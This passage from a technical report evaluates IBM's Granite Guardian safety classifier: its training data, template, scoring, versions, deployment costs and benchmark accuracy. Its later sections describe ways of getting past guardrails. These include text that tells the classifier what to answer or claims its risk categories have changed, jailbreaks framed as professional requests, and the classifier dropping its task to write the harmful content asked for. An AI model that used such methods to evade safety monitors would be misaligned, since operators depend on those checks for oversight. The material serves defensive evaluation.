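Guardian's training data was all in English, according to IBM Research, so it included no attacks written in less common languages, which the Attack Atlas lists as a way to disguise an attack. Prasanna Sattigeri, who led the project, credits Guardian's ability to work in other languages to the multilingual Granite model it is built on.

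The choice of training sources also affects how well Guardian's test scores measure its performance on unfamiliar prompts. Padhi and colleagues tested harm detection on eight public datasets, chosen partly to see how the classifiers would do on unfamiliar data, but four of them are related to the training sources. AegisSafetyTest takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that supplied the human-labelled training prompts. BeaverTails takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF too, and SafeRLHF reuses prompts from BeaverTails. The fourth dataset consists of responses to XSTest prompts, and the team had used XSTest's categories and examples to generate the harmless look-alikes. These links could help Guardian even if no prompt appears in both training and testing, so its scores on the other four datasets are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar prompts.

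### What IBM discloses about later versions

IBM has added abilities to Guardian with each new version, but its descriptions of the training data have hardly changed:

| Version | Main addition | What IBM discloses about the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Checks an agent's calls to outside tools | The same 18 annotators; synthetic data for hallucinations and jailbreaks |
| 3.2 (5 billion parameters) | Smaller model; checks conversations | The same data as before, plus synthetic data for conversations |
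| 3.3 | Optional written reasoning before the verdict | The same annotators and types of synthetic data; nothing about examples of reasoning |
| 4.1 | Better at applying customers' own rules | Nearly the same statement; nothing about examples of such rules |

IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* doesn't explicitly mention training data for tool calls. IBM's general documentation for the Granite Guardian family does, but it gives no amounts or methods.

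The Hugging Face user cgus reproduces IBM's account of Guardian 3.2 in *granite-guardian-3.2-5b-exl2*. IBM made this version by removing about 30% of Guardian 3.1's parameters and retraining the rest on the same data. It also added two risks: "harm engagement", when someone goes along with a harmful request, and "evasiveness", when someone avoids a question without giving a good reason. IBM tested both on sample conversations and reported AUC scores of 0.91 to 0.97. Mixtral produced the labels used as correct answers in that test, so the scores measure how closely Guardian agrees with Mixtral rather than with human judges.

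The gap in IBM's disclosures is clearest for version 4.1, from April 2026. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports results on a test in which the classifier checks whether a response follows rules such as ending with a particular word. The test measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on responses that follow the rules and on those that don't, so guessing gives about 0.5. Guardian 3.3 scored 0.458, Guardian 4.1 scored 0.844, and the ordinary Granite 4.1 model, given only instructions, scored 0.569. IBM attributes Guardian 4.1's lead over the ordinary model to Guardian's training, so IBM almost certainly added many examples of custom rules. But its statement on training data still describes only human labels for safety and synthetic data for hallucinations and jailbreaks.

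That statement also doesn't mention the HackerOne bounty or any new human labelling. It still describes annotators labelling responses that Granite and Mixtral models gave to Anthropic's prompts. If those are the 2024 labels, Guardian 4.1 was trained to recognise what people consider harmful partly on labelled replies from models that were by then at least 18 months old.

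## How Granite Guardian reaches a verdict

Granite Guardian is a language model that answers one question about a piece of text, and it should answer only "Yes" or "No". Whoever runs it supplies the text and a written definition of a risk. Software can then compare how likely the model was to give each answer and calculate a score between 0 and 1.

### The template

Every input to the first Guardian models follows the same pattern, which Padhi and colleagues call the safety instruction template. It has four parts:

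1. **A role.** The opening sentence tells the model that it is a safety agent and whether to judge the user's message or the assistant's.
2. **The text.** This sits between two markers that show where it starts and ends.
3. **One risk definition**, between a second pair of markers.
4. **A question.** The model must say whether the message is harmful under that definition, answering "Yes" or "No".

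In the paper's example, a user asks how to figure out the PIN code to a phone. Guardian should answer "Yes" under the definition of general harm.

A conventional classifier, such as the small BERT model that Rawat and colleagues trained, has a fixed set of outputs. To add a category, its owner has to collect labelled examples and train it again. Guardian instead estimates the probability of "Yes" given both the text and the definition, so a new definition can change the answer without changing the model's weights. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page for people who run the model on their own computers, shows the same question about explosive chemicals under two criteria, general harm and social bias. Guardian should flag the question under the first but not the second, and switching between them takes one short command.

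A customer can also write a definition that IBM never thought of, but the model may not apply it well. A model trained on about ten definitions might learn to recognize each one as a familiar label rather than follow definitions in general. Guardian 3.3 did no better than guessing when IBM gave it rules about things like the last word of a response, so this is a real concern for the earlier versions. Padhi and colleagues say customers need to test their own definitions.

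The template puts Guardian's instructions and the suspicious text in the same input, so an attacker can write a message that targets Guardian as well as the chatbot. The models Guardian protects have the same weakness. IBM warns in its model cards that such attacks may produce unexpected outputs.

### Which risks, and in which text?

The first release covered ten risks. IBM added function-call hallucination in version 3.1, and IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* adds harm engagement and evasiveness. The template needs different material for different risks:

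| Risk | What Guardian judges | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (the general category), social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence | A prompt or a response | The prompt, when judging a response |
| Jailbreaking | A prompt | Nothing |
| Context relevance | A retrieved document | The prompt |
| Groundedness | A response | The retrieved document |
| Answer relevance | A response | The prompt |
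| Function-call hallucination | A response containing a call to an outside tool | The prompt and a list of the available tools |
| Harm engagement, evasiveness | A response | The earlier messages |

Each of the three risks for retrieval-augmented generation matches one kind of bad example in the training data. An irrelevant document fails on context relevance, an ungrounded answer fails on groundedness, and an irrelevant answer fails on answer relevance.

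IBM's example of a groundedness failure concerns *Eat*, a film by Andy Warhol. According to the document, Jonas Mekas was born on 24 December 1922 and first showed the film on 16 July 1964. The response gives his date of birth as the date of the first showing. Because the false date appears in the document, Guardian has to check which fact it belongs to.

What each check catches depends on the exact wording of its definition. In the paper, profanity covers curse words and crude expressions but excludes slurs against particular groups, so a retailer that checks only for profanity could let a racial slur through. It would also need the social bias check. Unethical behaviour covers fraud and theft but excludes physical violence. General harm, the default, is meant to catch all of these, but its definition is only "content considered universally harmful", which gives the model little help with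 borderline cases.

The listed risks don't include instructions hidden in retrieved documents. The context relevance check measures whether a document helps answer the question, so a useful travel policy with a malicious sentence in it might well pass. The retailer could run the jailbreaking check on documents as if a user had typed them, but IBM designed that check for prompts, so this would need testing too.

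### From Granite to Granite Guardian

IBM made the first two classifiers by supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples with known answers. Padhi and colleagues started from the 2- and 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 "instruct" models, which IBM had already trained to follow instructions. They put each human-labelled or synthetic example into the template and used the result as the user's message, with the correct label, "Yes" or "No", as the assistant's reply.

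Training then raises the probability of the correct reply. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which for a single-word answer is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.65 has a loss of about 0.43. At 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. The team trained the model on the data up to seven times, with a learning rate of 0.000001 so that each update changed the model only slightly. It kept the version with the lowest loss on examples held back from training, which helps avoid a model that has merely memorised the training data.

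The team also tried starting from the base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The instruct models did better. Padhi and colleagues suggest this is because most instruct models have had safety training, so their internal states already distinguish desirable from undesirable outcomes. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that distinction to the words "Yes" and "No".

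This explanation is plausible, but IBM offers it as a hypothesis and doesn't report the scores behind the comparison. A simpler explanation is that the instruct models could already read a message in chat format and answer the question in it, and the team kept that format to make training easier. A base model had to learn these skills too. IBM could separate the two explanations by starting from a model trained to follow instructions without any safety examples.

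### Turning two words into a score

A language model doesn't simply choose a word. It gives a probability to every token it could write next, and "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens. Many classifiers compare only one token for each answer. Guardian's scoring method looks at the 20 likeliest tokens and adds up the variants:

score(Yes) = Σ exp(LL(u)), for every "Yes" variant *u* in the top 20

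score(No) = Σ exp(LL(s)), for every "No" variant *s* in the top 20

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of a token's probability. The exponential function undoes the logarithm, so each score is just a sum of ordinary probabilities. The software then takes the logarithms of the two sums and applies a softmax, a standard way to turn numbers into shares that add up to 1. The logarithms and exponentials cancel again, leaving

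probability of risk = score(Yes) / (score(Yes) + score(No))

Suppose someone sends the retailer's chatbot an ambiguous message. Guardian assigns a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.04 to "yes" and 0.01 to "YES", for a total of 0.65. It assigns 0.31 to "No" and 0.02 to "no", for a total of 0.33. The remaining 0.02 goes to other tokens, which the method ignores. The probability of risk is 0.65/0.98, or about 0.66.

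The retailer sets a threshold for that score. A threshold of 0.5 flags this message, but a threshold of 0.8 lets it through, because a score of 0.8 requires "Yes" to be four times as likely as "No", and here it is only about twice as likely. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent customers.

The variants hardly matter in this example, since "Yes" and "No" alone would give 0.60/0.91, also about 0.66. They matter more when the model splits an answer's probability among several spellings. Suppose "No" gets 0.40, "Yes" gets 0.35 and "yes" gets 0.15. The most likely token is "No", so the model writes it. But the probability of risk is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, which is above a threshold of 0.5. IBM's sample code for version 3.1 returns both the written label and the probability, and a developer should decide in advance which one to use.

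In their paper, Padhi and colleagues describe counting tokens that contain "yes" or "no", which taken literally would include "not" and "know". The 3.1 code instead counts only tokens that match either whole word, which is surely what they meant.

A score of 0.66 means that the model gave "Yes" about twice the probability of "No". It doesn't imply that 66% of messages with that score are harmful. Because the score is normalised over those two answers, it can also hide cases where the model was unlikely to give either. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.02 and "No" had 0.01, the score would still be about 0.67, even though the model was almost certain to write something else. The 3.1 code partly guards against this by returning the label "Failed" when the written answer is neither word.

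IBM's three worked examples for version 3.1 score 0.995 (advice on making a friend's flat stink), 0.997 (the Warhol film) and 0.990 (a faulty tool call). A threshold of 0.5 would give the same verdicts on them as a threshold of 0.8. But IBM chose these clear cases as demonstrations, and the threshold matters most in unclear ones. To find a good threshold, a company has to have people label a sample of its own messages and then test several thresholds on them.

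### What later versions changed

IBM has usually built each new Guardian on the latest Granite model. Version 3.1 added the check on function calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to outside tools. In IBM's example, a user asks for 15 comments on a video. The tool expects the video's ID under the name "aweme_id", but the agent drafts a call that uses "video_id", which would probably fail. Guardian can detect the wrong name before the agent sends the call.

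The check compares the call with the user's request and the tool's specification. It doesn't cover whether the company allows the action. Suppose a shopper asks the retailer's agent for a refund long after the deadline, and the agent prepares a correctly formatted refund call. The call does what the shopper asked, so it should pass. To stop it, the retailer would need a separate criterion based on its refund policy.

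Version 3.2 came out on 26 February 2025, according to LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*. It added two smaller models. One is the 5-billion-parameter version cut down from Guardian 3.1. The other, 3B-A800M, has about 3 billion parameters but uses only about 800 million of them for each token. IBM also extended Guardian to conversations, in which it assesses the last turn using the earlier ones as context. This should help when a user approaches a forbidden subject gradually and no single message looks alarming.

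IBM Research released version 3.3 on 1 August 2025. Developers can now ask for an immediate verdict or for written reasoning followed by a verdict. When asked for reasoning on the Warhol example, the model finds the relevant sentences, compares the dates, identifies the wrong one as Mekas's birthday, and quotes the words that contain the error. This reasoning helps people who have to correct the response or review a complaint.

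The reasoning can also be tedious. In one example in IBM's documentation, the model must judge whether a user's message containing a social security number includes personal information. The reasoning concludes early on that it does, then continues to "brainstorm new ideas", check its steps and refine its errors before the model answers "yes". IBM warns that the reasoning may contain unsafe content and may not be faithful, meaning it may not show how the model reached its verdict. In IBM's own tests, the reasoning did not consistently make Guardian more accurate.

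Reasoning also complicates the score, because the verdict is no longer the first thing the model writes. A developer who wants a probability has to take it from the point where the verdict appears. By then the reasoning usually points to one answer, which probably pushes the score towards 0 or 1 and makes a threshold less useful. IBM's examples for 3.3 and 4.1 use only the final "yes" or "no".

**Users' own criteria.** Customers could write their own definitions from the start, but IBM trained version 4.1, released in April 2026, to follow them much better. The criteria no longer have to concern safety, so a developer can ask, for example, whether each line of a poem starts with a capital letter. IBM Research also suggests using Guardian to score several answers to the same question and pick the best.

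The template changed to suit this. Version 4.1 has the role of a "judge agent", and an instruction block at the end of the conversation sets the mode, the criterion and the scoring rule. "Yes" now means that the text meets the criterion, so it can be a warning, as with "the message contains personal information", or a pass, as with "the response has no more than three sentences".

Mozilla.ai publishes a software wrapper for Guardian that treats every "yes" as a violation, according to its page *GraniteGuardian*. A retailer that wrote the criterion "the response follows our refund policy" would therefore block the correct responses and send out the wrong ones. The criterion should be "the response breaks our refund policy".

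The new scoring rule always refers to "the last assistant's text", even in IBM's example with the social security number, where the only text to judge comes from the user. IBM gives "yes" as the result, so the model apparently applies the rule to the user's text as intended, but a company that checks prompts should include this case in its tests.

Customers should also check the list of risks before upgrading. The 4.1 card doesn't mention harm engagement or evasiveness, although IBM's general documentation for the Guardian family still lists both. The card also doesn't define sexual content, but it lists it among the things the model can assess.

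Guardian 4.1 still seemed to be the newest full version at the start of December 2026. IBM's Granite page offered it for download in August, and IBM doesn't seem to have released a matching Guardian for its Granite 4.2 language models.

### Where to put it, and what each check costs

A company can place Guardian at several points in an application. In *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me*, the developer k33g (2026) attaches the 3B-A800M model to a small AI tool through "hooks", which let other software step in on messages, responses or tool calls. k33g uses Guardian for conversation safety and warns that it isn't a perfect detector.

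The position of a Guardian check affects how long users wait. Suppose the retailer's chatbot shows its first words after 0.3 seconds and finishes its reply after 3 seconds, and each Guardian check takes 0.2 seconds. These figures are illustrative, since IBM's cards for 3.1 and 4.1 give no timings.

If the retailer checks each prompt before starting the main model, the first words appear after 0.5 seconds, but it saves the cost of answering any prompt it blocks. It could hide the delay by starting the main model at the same time as the check and holding back the reply until the verdict arrives, but it would then pay for some replies that nobody sees. This would also be unsafe for an agent that could act before the check finished.

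**After the main model.** Guardian needs the finished response, so with both checks in place the shopper sees nothing for 3.4 seconds. The second check takes only 0.2 seconds. Most of the wait comes from no longer displaying the response word by word as it is generated. The retailer has to accept this wait if it wants to check groundedness or answer relevance before the shopper reads the reply, because neither can be assessed without a response.

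An agent that makes ten tool calls needs ten checks, which add 2 seconds. The delay is easier to justify when a call sends money or deletes a file than when it looks up the weather, so a company could check only the calls that are hard to undo.

Guardian checks one risk definition per run, so the retailer needs three runs per prompt to test for general harm, jailbreaking and social bias. With enough hardware it can do them simultaneously, but it still has to pay for all three. A run costs much more if the model also writes out its reasoning. IBM's sample code allows up to 2,048 tokens of output for version 3.3, compared with 20 for version 3.1.

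In the 3.1 and 4.1 model cards, IBM recommends the large Granite Guardian models where cost and speed requirements are moderate, such as for monitoring and spot checks. For stricter requirements, it recommends Granite-Guardian-HAP-38M, which has 38 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the 8-billion-parameter models. But that model recognises only hate, abuse and profanity, so it can't serve as a fast jailbreak filter for a busy chatbot.

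IBM's newer approach puts the check inside the main model. *Granite Guardian Library* offers four adapters, small sets of extra weights that change what a Granite model does while they are active. One adapter does most of the ordinary Guardian checks. Two others find and correct factual errors. The fourth checks a scenario against a written policy and can return "Ambiguous" when the verdict is uncertain, which would let the retailer have a person review a disputed refund.

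IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* explains how this saves time. A separate guardrail model has to read the whole conversation from the beginning, while an "activated" adapter can reuse the main model's computations on the text and start almost at once. IBM's *granite-switch-4.1-8b-preview*, from May 2026, combines 12 adapters with Granite 4.1 in one download. Its sample code checks whether a user's message is harmful and again produces a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

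This works only if the main model is a Granite model that the adapters fit. If the retailer uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, it still has to run the check separately. Mellea's *Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for IBM's open-source programming library, describes keeping the main model and running the check on a separate Granite model with the adapters.

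## How well Granite Guardian detects risks

Granite Guardian catches most of the openly harmful text in public test collections, often more than rival classifiers do. It misses far more when someone disguises a harmful request or adds text designed to fool the classifier. On a service where harmful messages are rare, most of its warnings may be false alarms.

### IBM's first results

In 2024, Padhi and colleagues tested the two original models on about 11,300 prompts and responses from public datasets, about 41% of them harmful. They used Guardian's definition of general harm and compared the results with those of four versions of Meta's Llama Guard and three sizes of Google's ShieldGemma.

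Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also reported recall, which is another name for the true positive rate, and precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The F1 score combines these two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the other three measures do. Padhi and colleagues used 0.5.

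| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard (4 versions) | 0.796–0.841 | 0.656–0.723 | 0.533–0.627 | 0.765–0.861 |
| ShieldGemma (3 sizes) | 0.748–0.772 | 0.404–0.438 | 0.262–0.295 | 0.849–0.886 |

The 8-billion-parameter Guardian had the best AUC and F1. The smaller Guardian had a lower AUC than every Llama Guard, including one with only 1 billion parameters, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless items.

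The comparison put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage. Its users have to choose a policy, and Padhi and colleagues chose only the one for dangerous content, although the test items also included hateful and sexual text. Llama Guard checks for a list of harms by default, so comparing Granite Guardian with it is fairer.

The larger Guardian's lead over Llama Guard looks weaker on individual datasets. It had the highest AUC only on AegisSafetyTest, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which all share a source with Guardian's training data. On ToxicChat, a set of questions that people typed into a chatbot demonstration, the original Llama Guard was slightly ahead, by 0.955 to 0.940. Llama Guard 3 8B was ahead on OpenAI's moderation dataset by 0.922 to 0.918, and a version of Llama Guard led on each of the three sets of XSTest responses.

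The larger Guardian was competitive on unfamiliar text, but there is little evidence that it was better. Llama Guard may have had an unfair advantage, because Padhi and colleagues didn't account for any test items that the rival models had seen in training.

IBM also published no separate accuracy scores for the checks on bias, violence, profanity or sexual content. It reports that Guardian caught every jailbreak prompt in ToxicChat when set to look for jailbreaking, but it doesn't give the false positive rate at that setting. Guardian may therefore also have flagged many prompts that weren't jailbreaks.

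### How many warnings would be right?

A customer has to pick one threshold, so they need to know what share of harmful items Guardian catches at a false positive rate they can accept. Padhi and colleagues measured this at three false positive rates. At a rate of 0.1, the larger model caught 68% of the harmful items.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day and 1% of them are harmful. Guardian would catch 680 of the 1,000 harmful messages and miss 320. It would also flag 9,900 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only about 6% of its 10,580 warnings would be correct. Reviewing a day's warnings by hand, at one minute each, would take about 176 hours.

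The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on *p*, the share of messages that are harmful:

share right = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If 10% of the messages were harmful, 43% of the warnings would be correct, but if only 0.1% were harmful, less than 1% of the warnings would be correct.

The retailer could raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms. With 1% of messages harmful, the published rates give these results:

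| False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 680 | 320 | 9,900 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 290 | 710 | 990 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 72 | 928 | 99 | 42% |

At the strictest setting, Guardian misses more than nine in ten harmful messages, and most of its warnings are still wrong. Competing models have the same problem. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32% of harmful messages at a rate of 0.01, slightly more than Guardian, but only 3% at 0.001.

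The threshold of 0.5 is looser than any of these settings. Given the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test, a precision of 0.781 and a recall of 0.735 imply a false positive rate of about 0.14. At that rate, the retailer would get nearly 14,000 false alarms a day.

The real number would probably be lower, because the test datasets contain many harmless items that resemble harmful ones, while most shoppers just want to know where their parcel is. But the retailer can only find out by running Guardian on its own messages. Until then, it would be unwise to suspend a customer's account because of a single warning.

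### Checking answers against documents

Padhi and colleagues tested groundedness detection on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, in which people had marked whether each text agreed with its source. The larger Guardian model had an average AUC of 0.854, second to MiniCheck's 0.873. MiniCheck is a 7-billion-parameter model built for this task, and it splits a response into individual facts and checks each one.

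This is a good result for a model that also has to detect violence and jailbreaks. But WeCheck, another specialist model, scored 0.850 with 0.4 billion parameters, about a twentieth of Guardian's size. A company that only wants to check its staff assistant's answers against the travel policy may not need a model as large as Guardian.

Guardian's results also varied a lot between datasets. Its AUC was 0.946 on conversational claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia but only 0.719 on one set of machine-written news summaries. Padhi and colleagues give no scores for the other two document checks, context relevance and answer relevance.

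IBM's documentation says that, as of 2 October 2025, Granite Guardian had always ranked in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for groundedness. According to Ollama, version 4.1 has a balanced accuracy of 0.760 on that benchmark, or 0.764 when it writes out its reasoning first. It therefore gets about one verdict in four wrong when supported and unsupported claims are weighted equally, and the extra reasoning hardly helps.

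### From safety filter to general judge

Version 4.1 is slightly worse than version 3.3 at the job for which IBM originally built Guardian. Ollama gives these scores for the two models, without written reasoning on the first two tests:

| Test | Measure | Guardian 3.3 | Guardian 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, on datasets unlike the training data | F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Errors in an agent's tool calls | Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
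| Whether a response meets listed requirements (InfoBench, labels from GPT-4) | Balanced accuracy | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| The same, with labels from people | Balanced accuracy | 0.535 | 0.706 |

The two-point fall in the safety score is small and may be partly chance. The gains on custom requirements are much larger. IBM seems to have put most of its effort into making Guardian a general judge of text and accepted no improvement on safety.

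IBM's *Granite*, a product page from August 2026, says that Guardian outperforms similar models on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and profanity. But the page's table for version 4.1 tests how well models choose the best of several answers to maths, coding and instruction-following problems, and none of its six tests measures safety. Guardian scored 70.29 overall, ahead of rivals with up to 70 billion parameters, while a perfect judge would have scored 81.54. The rivals are reward models and general judges, which developers use to rank answers.

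Based on these figures, a retailer that uses version 3.3 only to block abuse has little reason to upgrade. If it also runs a refund agent or wants to enforce its own rules, version 4.1 is probably the better choice.

### GuardBench

IBM's most prominent claim about Guardian's accuracy is based on *GuardBench*, a benchmark from outside the company. Bassani and Sanchez built it at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre because guardrails had no standard test, which made results in different papers hard to compare. It combines 40 datasets, five of them new. They presented it in November 2024, before IBM had released its own paper on Guardian.

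The public leaderboard followed in spring 2025. According to IBM Research, IBM's models took six of the top ten places, and Guardian 3.1 8B, 3.0 8B and 3.2 5B took the first three. The top four IBM models scored 85% or 86%, while the four NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

The scores are better evidence of how well Granite Guardian detects risks than the number of places IBM took, because IBM had released several closely related versions within a few months. A company with one equally good classifier could have taken only one place.

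IBM trained Guardian only on English, but GuardBench also tests prompts in French, German, Italian and Spanish. In May 2025, the overall scores on the GuardBench leaderboard were plain averages of six groups of results, two for English prompts and responses and apparently one for each of the other languages. If so, a model with an overall score of 86% must have averaged at least 79% in the other four languages, even with perfect results in English. For comparison, Llama Guard 3 1B scored 78% on English prompts and between 66% and 69% in what seem to be the other languages.

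That is strong evidence that Guardian works in major European languages, but a company can't infer much from it about how well Guardian works in Swahili or Bengali. IBM's documentation still describes Guardian as tested only on English.

On 25 November 2026, IBM was still telling customers that its models "hold six of the top 10 spots". The sentence appeared under an introduction to Guardian 4.1, which came out about a year after the original ranking. IBM didn't date the result or name the six models. The ranking is good evidence about the versions available in spring 2025, but it can't show how well 4.1 performs, and it's unclear where IBM's models rank now.

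Some other guardrail comparisons come from organisations with a stake in the market. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), published through Red Hat on 2 October 2026, compares a product called Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and speed. IBM owns Red Hat, so the article isn't independent of IBM, and a good result for Red Hat's guardrails wouldn't necessarily mean that Guardian performs well. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, made its guardrail comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, one of IBM's competitors in this field.

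### Prompts that no public dataset contains

A guardrail that scores high on public datasets may do worse against new attacks. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, a study from the Joint Research Centre, describes guardrails' resistance to altered inputs and attacks as "largely unexplored". Two outside tests have since examined Guardian under such conditions.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets. The other 145 were new, and most of them put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a research project or a security audit. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the ten:

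| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard 7B (Allen AI) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 65.7 |

Guardian 3.3 came third overall, but its accuracy fell by 38 points on the new prompts. The drop is similar when only harmful prompts are counted. Young's totals imply that Guardian 3.3 caught about 82% of the harmful public prompts and between 43% and 50% of the harmful new ones. Little of the drop therefore seems to come from the mix of prompts, although the public set includes about 500 easy, harmless ones and nearly all the new prompts are harmful.

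The 5-billion-parameter Guardian's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points from the public prompts to the new ones because it did badly on both. This small drop doesn't support Young's suggestion that the model may be a better choice where a company expects new attacks. On the new prompts, it beat Guardian 3.3 by less than three points, well within the margin of error of about eight points, and it blocked many more harmless messages.

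Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the company's supplier database. In another, a user asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information). Young counts both as harmful, and the annotators agreed closely on the labels. But real suppliers need access to databases, and a security trainer could well ask the second question. A filter that blocked both would annoy many legitimate users, so some of Guardian's "misses" may be reasonable decisions.

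Young acknowledges that the new prompts are another source of bias, because they use styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. The result is still useful to the retailer, because real fraudsters also choose approaches they expect to work.

### When the classifier starts chatting

Young also found that in 11.1% of cases, Guardian 3.2 5B wrote a long reply to the prompt, as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it. Some of these replies contained the harmful material requested, such as scripts for manipulating people or complete disinformation articles. One of NVIDIA's guardrails did the same in 13.6% of cases.

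Young says this happens because developers built these classifiers from general chat models, and some prompts bring the old behaviour back. IBM built Guardian this way. But the test may have contributed to the problem, because Young used a separate system prompt for each model to get a verdict. IBM warns customers that departing from its prescribed template may lead to harmful outputs. Young doesn't report this failure in Guardian 3.3, whose accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across seven templates.

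The failure probably also explains why Young reports that the 5-billion-parameter model blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts but allowed only 12.5%. The other 37.6% may have produced no readable verdict.

Young says this failure can turn a defence into a means of attack. That seems overstated for most applications, because the retailer's software would read Guardian's output and never show it to the shopper. The practical danger is that the software finds neither "Yes" nor "No" and lets the message through. A developer can prevent this by treating a missing verdict as a warning.

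### Text aimed at the classifier

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with more than 100,000 examples. They collected over 150 policy documents from areas such as finance, law, education and human resources, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. For each rule, they had a language model with few safeguards write examples that broke it, then had each one rewritten as a harmless example on the same subject.

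The two Guardian models in the test, with 3 and 5 billion parameters, had average F1 scores of 0.774 and 0.749. By a simple average of the published results, they ranked first and second among 19 guardrails. One or the other led in seven of the 12 areas, including finance, law, education and both parts of human resources. They were weaker on social media. These results are the best outside evidence that Guardian suits IBM's business customers.

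Kang and colleagues then added adversarial text to the harmful examples to get them past the guardrails. The additions included distracting reasoning tasks, instructions to the classifier on what to answer, and claims that the risk categories had changed. They used automated methods to improve the wording based on the models' responses. To make the comparison fair, they used only examples that the five strongest guardrails had all caught without the added text.

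| Guardrail | Share of previously caught examples that got through |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (with GPT-4o) | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 67.7% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

Granite Guardian did worst of the five. It let through around 99% of the examples in education and all three areas of social media. It did best on material related to the EU's AI Act, where it let through 67%.

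Kang and colleagues don't explain why Guardian fell so far behind WildGuard. One possible reason is that IBM designed Guardian to apply whatever definition appears in its input, so text claiming that the definition has changed may influence it more than it would influence a classifier with a fixed task. If so, IBM's work on custom rules could make the problem worse, unless the training also taught Guardian to ignore rules in the text it is judging. The results Ollama lists for version 4.1 don't include this kind of attack.

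Kang and colleagues tested only the guardrails, so the 92.8% doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a whole application. The main model would also receive the added text, and it might refuse the request or get confused. Even so, IBM's reported jailbreak rate of 0.03% for Granite with Guardian may not hold against someone who has downloaded Guardian and practised on it.

WildGuard's result also shows that this weakness isn't inevitable. In Young's test, WildGuard did slightly worse than Guardian 3.3 on new prompts disguised as professional requests, but here it was much harder to fool than Guardian 5B. As Rawat and colleagues found with other companies' detectors, the best detector depends on the kind of attack.

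### Harmless messages that Guardian blocks

The outside tests also give some idea of how often Guardian interferes with ordinary use. Guardian 3.3 failed to clear 12% of Young's harmless prompts, most of which came from a public collection of ordinary conversations with an assistant. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard failed to clear 8% to 9%. Llama Guard 3 8B failed to clear fewer than 3%, but it caught only 22% of the harmful prompts.

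At Young's rates, the retailer with 1,000 harmful messages in 100,000 would catch 771 of them and get 11,880 false alarms. Only about 6% of the warnings would be correct, about the same share as with the first Guardian in IBM's own test.

The harmless examples in Poly-Guard are harder because Kang and colleagues wrote them to resemble violations. They published F1 and recall for each area, and from these it is possible to estimate the false positive rates, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples:

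| Area | Guardian 3B | Guardian 5B |
|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 48% | 23% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 33% | 10% |

The smaller model has a higher average score and catches more violations, but in these two areas it also blocks two or three times as many harmless messages as the larger one. In finance it blocks far fewer, an estimated 4% of harmless messages. A bank could therefore see far fewer false alarms than a social network using the same Guardian model.

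Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that text can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another, depending on who wrote it, why and for whom, and that Guardian doesn't fully take this context into account. They also say the field lacks standard definitions for some risks and reliable tests for them.

A company can supply some of the missing context in a custom definition. For example, a fraud department could write a criterion that allows questions about how scams work but flags requests to carry one out. But Guardian can't determine from a definition whether the person asking works in the fraud department, so the application has to verify that another way, such as with a staff login.

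## From free tools to paid products: AI Atlas Nexus and watsonx

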